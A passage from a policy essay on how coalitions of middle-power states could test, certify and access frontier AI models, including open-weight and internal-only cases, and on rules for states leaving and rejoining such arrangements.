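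In *The Moonshot*, the policy writer Anton Leicht considers a more ambitious plan, in which a coalition of democracies would try to reach the frontier itself. Europe would bring its large economy, Canada and Britain their researchers, and Japan and South Korea more money and their chip industries. Australia, Canada and Norway could host the data centres. He notes that Europe has neither a frontier developer nor the computing power to train a frontier model, and worries that the partners would quarrel. The project would be extremely expensive and would not establish whether Heron was safe. But the coalition would lose less by excluding Heron, which might make the other designs more credible.

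In *Import Imperatives*, Leicht also looks at how countries could secure the AI they import. This seems the better place to start because most middle powers will depend on foreign models for years, even if they try to build their own. They can also ask for testing rights when they negotiate supply.

Testing capacity is the easiest of the three to pool. Britain, Japan and Canada could share a secure laboratory without threatening anyone, and smaller countries could pay for tests in their own languages. A joint laboratory might also get better terms from developers than each institute would alone. But it could not force developers to grant access, so the members would also need to pool at least some of their market power. They could begin with a joint rule that a company selling them a frontier model must answer the laboratory's questions.

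### Models that nobody sells

All these designs are weaker if the developer publishes Heron's weights instead of selling the model. An import ban won't stop people from downloading them, and the developer may have few sales to lose.

Mutual recognition works well in this case because Japan's institute can download Heron, test it without filters and share the results. The outside state cannot block this once the weights are public, but the report comes too late to influence the release. Members could still ban domestic cloud companies and other businesses from offering Heron, which would limit ordinary use. Criminals would ignore the ban, so members would mainly need the report to prepare their defences.

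A developer might also keep Heron for its own research, leaving no product to ban or tax and no copy to download. Of the designs, only certification was made for this situation, because it would require a licence before training began. But it depends on the developer's home government, which here is outside the arrangement.

Members could get some information by setting conditions on the sale of the developer's other products. If the company sells an older model in Europe, they could require it, as a condition of sale, to describe any more capable model it uses internally, including the tests it has run and any serious incidents. The AI Act already covers some internal models. The company could lie, and the members would have trouble catching it, but a false answer to a regulator carries more risk than saying nothing. This approach would not work for a military laboratory or a company with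 no foreign sales.

### Making it easy to return

About half of the countries that leave international organisations come back, so an arrangement should have rules for return before anyone leaves. Under the Paris climate agreement, a returning state only has to file its papers and is a member again 30 days later, which is how the United States returned in February 2021. Countries that want to join the World Trade Organization have to negotiate terms with its members, which took Russia 19 years. If an AI arrangement took that long to admit a leading state, that state's developers would have built many generations of models outside it.

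*Open accession* means that any state can join once it meets published conditions, without a political vote. To join a testing arrangement, a state might need to have a working institute, pass a review by members' experts and agree to share results. A returning state's institute could probably pass a shorter review if it had maintained its methods.

A drawback of easy return is that states lose less by leaving. A government could also leave to come back on better terms. Iceland left the International Whaling Commission in 1992 and returned ten years later with a reservation to the ban on commercial whaling. Members could refuse returning states new exemptions and charge them the dues they missed. When the United States returned to UNESCO in 2023, it agreed to pay more than $600 million in arrears. The charge should not be so large that a new government prefers to stay out.

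*Technical membership* would let an institute or a laboratory take part even when its government does not want to join politically. The OECD's system for chemical data works somewhat like this, with Brazil, India and South Africa taking part fully without belonging to the OECD. An American university or testing company could join the working groups, use the shared methods and have its results recognised, while the US government stayed out and had no vote on the rules.

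Technical recognition has to be explicitly separated from politics, or political disputes will disrupt it. The EU and Switzerland recognised each other's tests of medical devices until May 2021, when Switzerland ended negotiations on a much wider treaty and the EU declined to update the agreement on devices. Swiss manufacturers lost their easy access to the EU market, although their devices were as safe as before. Members of an AI arrangement could promise not to end technical recognition over an unrelated dispute, and to give a year's notice if they ended it for any other reason.

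A leading state might also accept part of the arrangement before it accepts the whole. Iverson (2024) adds a second tier to Nordhaus's club, for countries that charge a fixed fraction of the first tier's average carbon price. These countries avoid the tariffs, and because their price rises with the first tier's, the first tier has a reason to raise its own. In his model, emissions fall four and a half times as much as when every country acts alone, though this is a third of the ideal cut.

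Iverson's result puts the United States and the EU in the first tier, so it doesn't show that the design would work with the United States outside. Second-tier status could still be useful, though. A state with this status might report serious incidents and allow tests of models only after release. In exchange, its developers would pay a lower levy and its institute would receive some of the members' warnings. A government that has promised its voters never to accept global rules might find this status easier to accept than full membership, and its institute would still be working with the others if a later government wanted to rejoin.
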